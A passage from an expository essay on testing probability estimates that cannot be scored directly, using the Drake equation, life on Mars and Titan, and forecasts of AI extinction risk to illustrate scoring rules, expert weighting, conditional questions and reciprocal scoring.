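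4. What happens with other reasonable inputs? One commenter on Slate Star Codex recommends simply making up the numbers more than once, and not relying on them if the answer changes too much. Lineweaver and Davis's lower limit of 13% for fl would have failed this test.
5. What finding would change the number, and by how much? A person who cannot name one is probably not basing the number on evidence.
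6. Is the answer more precise than the inputs? If each of several factors could be wrong by half, the second digit of their product means nothing.

The claim needs equally careful wording. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of an asteroid catastrophe is lower if we assume that people would try to deflect the asteroid. If they were certain to succeed, the chance would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare. An estimator can leave human action out for asteroids but not for AI, because there is no danger unless people build the systems, and companies try to make their products controllable in any case. Anyone estimating such a risk should therefore state what precautions they assume.

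An estimator can answer all six questions and still be wrong, or can choose inputs to reach a conclusion they had already settled on. But listing the inputs partly meets the demand that governments give reasons, because a minister can publicly defend or abandon a particular input, which is impossible when the estimate is only a percentage.

### One estimate written twice

The chance of finding life on Mars, which an earlier example split into four stages, can serve as a trial. Here is a bad way to report it:

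> Our four-stage probabilistic model shows that there is a 0.614% chance of finding life on Mars by 2060.

A reader cannot tell whether fossils would count, or bacteria that an earlier lander had brought from Earth. "Model" suggests data, although all four inputs are guesses, and the third digit is meaningless. The same estimate could read:

> There is about a 0.6% chance (1 in 170) that by the end of 2060 a space mission will find living microbes on Mars that no spacecraft carried there. We have very low confidence in this figure because all four inputs in the table below are judgements. Each best value is the average of the values we think plausible. The first stage matters most. If a rover found definite fossils of Martian microbes, that stage would rise to nearly 100% and the answer to about 3%, or higher if space agencies responded by drilling more. If nobody had funded a deep drill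 by 2045, we would lower the third stage to about 2% and the answer to 0.06%. We assume that agencies will keep exploring Mars at roughly the present rate. The estimate is too rough to distinguish 0.5% from 1%.
>
> | Stage, given those above it | Best value | Range | Answer if only this input changes |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Life began on Mars or reached it naturally | 20% | 1 to 50% | 0.03 to 1.5% |
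> | Some of it is still alive | 30% | 5 to 60% | 0.1 to 1.2% |
> | A mission takes a sample where it lives | 20% | 5 to 50% | 0.15 to 1.5% |
> | The instruments recognise it | 50% | 20 to 80% | 0.2 to 1% |

The second version is much longer, and its central estimate is no more likely to be right. But a biologist who thinks life begins almost anywhere conditions allow can put 90% on the first stage, get 2.7%, and see immediately which input to dispute.

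## Testing an estimate that cannot be scored

Readers can see which input to the Mars estimate to dispute, but nobody will be able to score the estimate before 2060, and nobody will ever score most estimates of how many civilisations the galaxy contains. Such estimates can still fail tests. The most decisive test requires a spacecraft, but others require only a panel of forecasters or an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

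### Tests on the estimate itself

The easiest test is to redo the calculation from its published description. When Lumina rebuilt the Fermi paradox simulation, it found a small gap between 48% and 52%, and it could not reproduce the update on the absence of alien settlers. The paper's formula for the absence of civilisations that use a whole galaxy's energy did not contain N, the number of civilisations, so that number could not have affected the result. A supplement to the paper had a more plausible version, and the main conclusion still held. Redoing a calculation can reveal slips and missing steps, but it cannot show that an assumption is wrong, because it uses the same assumptions.

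A coherence check takes just as little effort. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one, and splitting the event into cases must not change its total probability. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of nuclear use next year at 1%. She also thinks there is a 25% chance of a serious crisis, with a 4.5% chance of nuclear use if there is one and 0.5% if there is not. The cases add up to 0.25 × 4.5% + 0.75 × 0.5%, or 1.5%, so she must change at least one of her four numbers.

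Time can be split in the same way. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to 9.5% over a century, and a risk of 5% a century comes to about 1 in 1,950 a year. Someone who answers 0.1% for next year and 2% for the century must believe that the danger will soon fall steeply.

These checks matter most for tiny probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Their estimates for the separate cases will then tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. A gap between the two totals shows that the person has no settled number, but not which total is closer to the truth.

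The next step is to vary each judged factor and see which one changes the answer most. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up, so each factor accounts for a share of the total variance. A log-uniform distribution over k orders of magnitude has a variance of k²/12. In Sandberg and colleagues' version of the Drake equation, the share of suitable planets on which life begins, fl, contributes about 850. The other six factors together contribute 6.9, of which 5.3 comes from L, which covers eight orders. Learning the exact values of the first three factors would reduce the total variance by less than a tenth of one per cent.

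This test depends on the ranges somebody chose. The participants at Green Bank gave fl a single value, so by this measure fl would have contributed nothing to their uncertainty.

An estimator can also apply the method to past data and compare the result with what followed. This is easy for a trend, but a good result doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since von Foerster's population curve would have done well in such a test. A factor product usually has one unknown answer, but people may since have measured some of its inputs. At Green Bank the participants guessed that 20 to 50% of stars have planets, and the share is close to 100%. They also guessed one to five habitable planets per system, while recent figures for Earth-size planets in the right orbits are 0.2 to 0.5. Both ranges missed, but in opposite directions, so their product, 0.2 to 2.5 habitable planets per star, still contains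 today's figure. Anyone using the group's other guesses should widen them a good deal.

### Scoring the forecaster

Although the estimate itself cannot be scored, we can score the person who made it on questions that do have answers. For a single forecast, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

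| Probability given | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999998 | 10⁻¹² | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists both among the *proper* scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 90% would worsen the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% would worsen it to 0.30. If the rule used the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, exaggerating would improve the expected score, from 0.42 at 70% to 0.30 at 100%.

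The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over rare events. When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 1 in a million only slightly more than a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic score penalizes it three times as much, and gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset.

### Weighting experts by known answers

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed a way to score experts who give ranges for quantities. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the procedure. The organiser asks every expert the question of interest and also *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. Seed questions about the future are better than ones about the past, and those from the experts' own field are closer to the real question than those from a neighbouring field.

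Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. With 20 seed questions, that means counts of about 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's percentiles were accurate. An expert scores 0.97 if the counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, but 0.00014 if they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, with half the true values outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

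Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave very wide ranges. The organiser therefore also computes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights each expert by the product of the two scores. Information scores usually differ far less between experts than calibration scores do, so the overconfident expert in the example has almost no influence.

Experts need this kind of checking. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies.

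That score of 32 to 1 overstates the method's advantage, because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier validation work, and adds that performance was measured with the same formula that set the weights. A better test would use the answers to the questions the organisers cared about, but those answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. They were less well calibrated than equal weights on the new questions, but their ranges were much narrower.

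Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges instead of only best guesses. A 2019 draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared ways of getting a single prediction from a panel. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on averaging their best guesses by 29%. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 43%.

Seed questions are also less independent than the p-value calculation requires. If ten of them concern prices in the same year, one unexpected recession can give a careful expert a very poor score. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. Researchers have also begun to apply the weights to language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), the weights gave the best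 balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

For a factor like fl, the organiser could ask chemists to predict the results of experiments that are still running. Their answers would show which chemists give honest ranges about laboratory chemistry. The organiser would still have to assume that those chemists are equally honest about the origin of life. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives little support to this kind of assumption, because accuracy on short-run questions there had no link with views about 2100.

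### Why scores miss mistakes about rare events

Even a long record may not expose someone who exaggerates small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule or about a trillion under the Brier rule.

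This is because G's fault affects only one event in a hundred and adds little to its score even there. Averaged over all events, the fault adds about 0.000025 to G's logarithmic score and 0.0000003 to its Brier score. Luck moves the logarithmic score on any single event by around 0.5 and the Brier score by around 0.2. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows with the square of the ratio between luck's effect on a single event and the fault's average effect. Narayanan and Kapoor worked in round powers of ten. Keeping the constants gives about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score.

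They conclude that a habit of overestimating such risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That is true when F and G are compared by their overall scores on separate questions, but the result depends heavily on this design. If F and G forecast the same events, chance affects their scores in mostly the same way, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to detect the habit under either rule.

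A check on low probabilities alone needs fewer events still. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened. If 1% was right, the chance of that was only 5%. Challenging forecasts of 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 events, and forecasts of one in a million would take 3 million. It would also take about 300 events to tell 3% from 0.38%, the median probabilities of human extinction by AI given by AI experts and superforecasters respectively. On average, nine of the 300 would happen at the higher rate and about one at the lower.

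An organiser could collect 300 unlikely events, such as coups, bank failures and record floods, in a few years and test whether a person overstates the probability of ordinary rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on track records would still hold for events with no precedent, because the test would not show whether the person overstates the probability of those. In its 2025 review of the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming projects.

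Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards. An estimate of zero risks an infinite penalty, while an overestimate brings almost no penalty, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should choose a figure towards the top of it. They add that the rule rewards the mean of the range, while what we call a person's true belief may be closer to the median. But for an event that can happen only once, the mean is the right probability, as the two-stage example showed, so the rule rewards the correct number even though nobody can check it.

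### Earlier questions about a later event

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that ought to change the long-run estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conditional Trees* for the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking what would make them substantially more worried, and turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

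They then measured how much a forecaster would learn from the answer to each question. A useful question must have a fair chance of changing the estimate. The measure is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, where uncertainty means the logarithmic score the forecaster expects to get. The following example is for a forecaster whose estimate is now 1%.

| Chance of the early event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not | Uncertainty removed |
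|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The third column follows from the others, since the two outcomes must average to 1%. McCaslin and colleagues built a version of this rule into their survey. The program prompted people to revise their answers if their probability of the early event, multiplied by their probability of extinction given that event, exceeded their overall probability of extinction.

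Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular one. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The answer to one popular question, about a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by imitating a person in conversation, would remove 0.27% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The answer to the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 while the world responds ineffectually, would remove 6.3%.

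The comparison somewhat favours the new questions, because the same eight people had helped choose them from the 75, while the popular ones were included because many users had answered them. The ratings also varied widely, and for every question at least one person thought the answer would tell them little or nothing.

Superforecasters and a separate group of worried experts both gave the top rating for 2030 to the question of whether AI systems will have cut off a substantial number of people in some country from their money, the vote, free movement, the internet, or certain housing or jobs. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and said such an event would multiply it by about 13. The experts began at about 17% and said the event would nearly double the risk. The estimates would then be roughly 3% and 32%, and the gap between them would shrink from 67-fold to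 about tenfold.

This makes part of an otherwise untestable disagreement testable. If a sceptic gives the event a 1% chance by 2030 and a worried expert gives it 10%, the evidence would favour the expert's view by ten to one if the event happens, and the sceptic's by 1.1 to one if it doesn't. But neither result tests the step from the early event to extinction. The forecasters have only predicted how they would change their minds, and they may not change them that way. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions resolve. In August 2024 the institute also opened the four most informative questions to the public on Metaculus, along with the extinction question itself.

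### Scoring forecasters against one another

When a question will never resolve, or won't resolve in time, an organiser can reward people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two groups that cannot communicate, and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast.

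Forecasters can be rewarded for matching each other's answers, in the hope that strangers will find it easiest to agree on the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, search the internet briefly and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and they expect careful people to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing the work too.

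Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within the month, such as the price of oil and the number of Covid-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for the best Brier scores, the second could win prizes for forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes by lottery. Accuracy scores are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower scores are better.

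| Group | Median error, best guesses | Median error, whole ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as Brier scoring for best guesses and slightly worse for whole ranges. However, the panel whose forecasts people had to predict was competing for a prize for the best Brier scores, so those forecasts were still tied to actual outcomes. That tie is missing for a question about 2100, where each group can only try to predict the other's forecasts.

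A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with no new policy and under each of 13 policies. Each person's bonus depended on the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supports some of the ranking, such as the forecasters' judgment that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would have little effect. It gives weaker support to their top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, though they were judging a stricter version than most American states adopted.

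Only the forecasts of total deaths could be checked against what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The two teams never spoke to each other, yet their forecasts agreed closely and were both much too low, presumably because the teams had read the same models and news. Agreement between panels is evidence that they relied on the same information, but it isn't evidence that the information was good.

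Participants can also game the method. Someone with a friend on the other team could agree on answers with them, and someone who knows a fact that the others lack has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

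Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict others' answers, suits extinction risks. It works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and if they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Where there is hardly any evidence, more effort may not help much. Now that the tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, has published its medians, future participants can start from those and adjust them slightly. Their answers might then converge without anyone having learned anything. A person with unusual views who assumes that others share them will also score badly, even if the views are right.

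### What a second origin of life would do

The strongest test of an estimate is a discovery, and an estimator can work out beforehand how a discovery would change the estimate. Suppose a probe finds microbes on another body in the solar system, and biologists establish that they arose independently of life on Earth. The chance of finding life on one more suitable world is fl, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of fl by that value and rescales the results so they sum to one.

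A person might give 50% to "almost never", with fl at one in a billion, and 50% to "almost always", with fl close to 1. The discovery is a billion times more probable in the second case, so the posterior for "almost always" is 99.9999999%. Someone who had given "almost always" only 1% would end up above 99.99999%. The table shows how the discovery changes the more complex priors given earlier.

| Prior on fl | Median before | Median after | Chance that fl is below 0.01, before | After |
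|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.84 | 6% | 0.04% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 80% | 1% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻²⁰ to 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Sandberg and colleagues | 0.63 | Almost 1 | 48% | 0.007% |

One discovery, such as life on Saturn's moon Titan, would nearly end the argument about priors. The medians of the two log-uniform rows differ by a factor of 100,000 before the discovery, but the rows become identical after it, because it rules out the tiny values on which they disagreed. Lumina applied a discovery of life on Titan to the whole Drake equation, and also raised the number of habitable places per system, since moons would then count. The chance that we are the only detectable civilisation in the galaxy fell from 48.5% to 6.6% with Lumina's version of Sandberg and colleagues' prior, and from 23% to 13.6% with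 a much narrower prior on fl. The chance stays above zero because life may still rarely lead to a detectable civilisation.

Lumina sees the size of the first change as a sign that the prior is too extreme, since it implies that life begins either almost always or almost never. The calculation is still useful for testing a prior without waiting for a discovery. If researchers found a single second origin, someone with Sandberg and colleagues' distribution should be over 98% sure that life begins on more than 99% of suitable planets. If researchers instead established that life had never begun on one suitable world, the same person should be 97% sure that fl is below 0.01, up from 48%. With the first log-uniform prior, that figure would rise only from 80% to 84%. Anyone who would not change their mind as much as Sandberg and colleagues' prior requires after learning about one planet does not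 hold that prior and should narrow the distribution.

Real evidence would be less clear than this. In 2005 Chris McKay and Heather Smith worked out that organisms living in Titan's liquid methane might consume hydrogen, and in 2010 an analysis of spacecraft data suggested that hydrogen was flowing down towards the surface. No known lifeless process explains the flow, but the probe that landed on Titan did not find the shortage of hydrogen near the ground that such organisms should cause. If such a signal is five times as probable with life as without it, someone at 50% for "almost always" should move only to 83%.

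The chance of a mistake limits how much even a direct find should change an estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that scientists would announce independent life when the microbes had really come from Earth, or were not alive. The announcement is then only about 100 times more probable if life almost always begins than if it rarely does, however small fl is in the rare case. A person who gave a 50% chance to life almost always beginning would move to 99%, and a person who gave it 1% would move to only 50%. To persuade the second person, biologists would have to show that the microbes do not share our genetic code or our ancestry.
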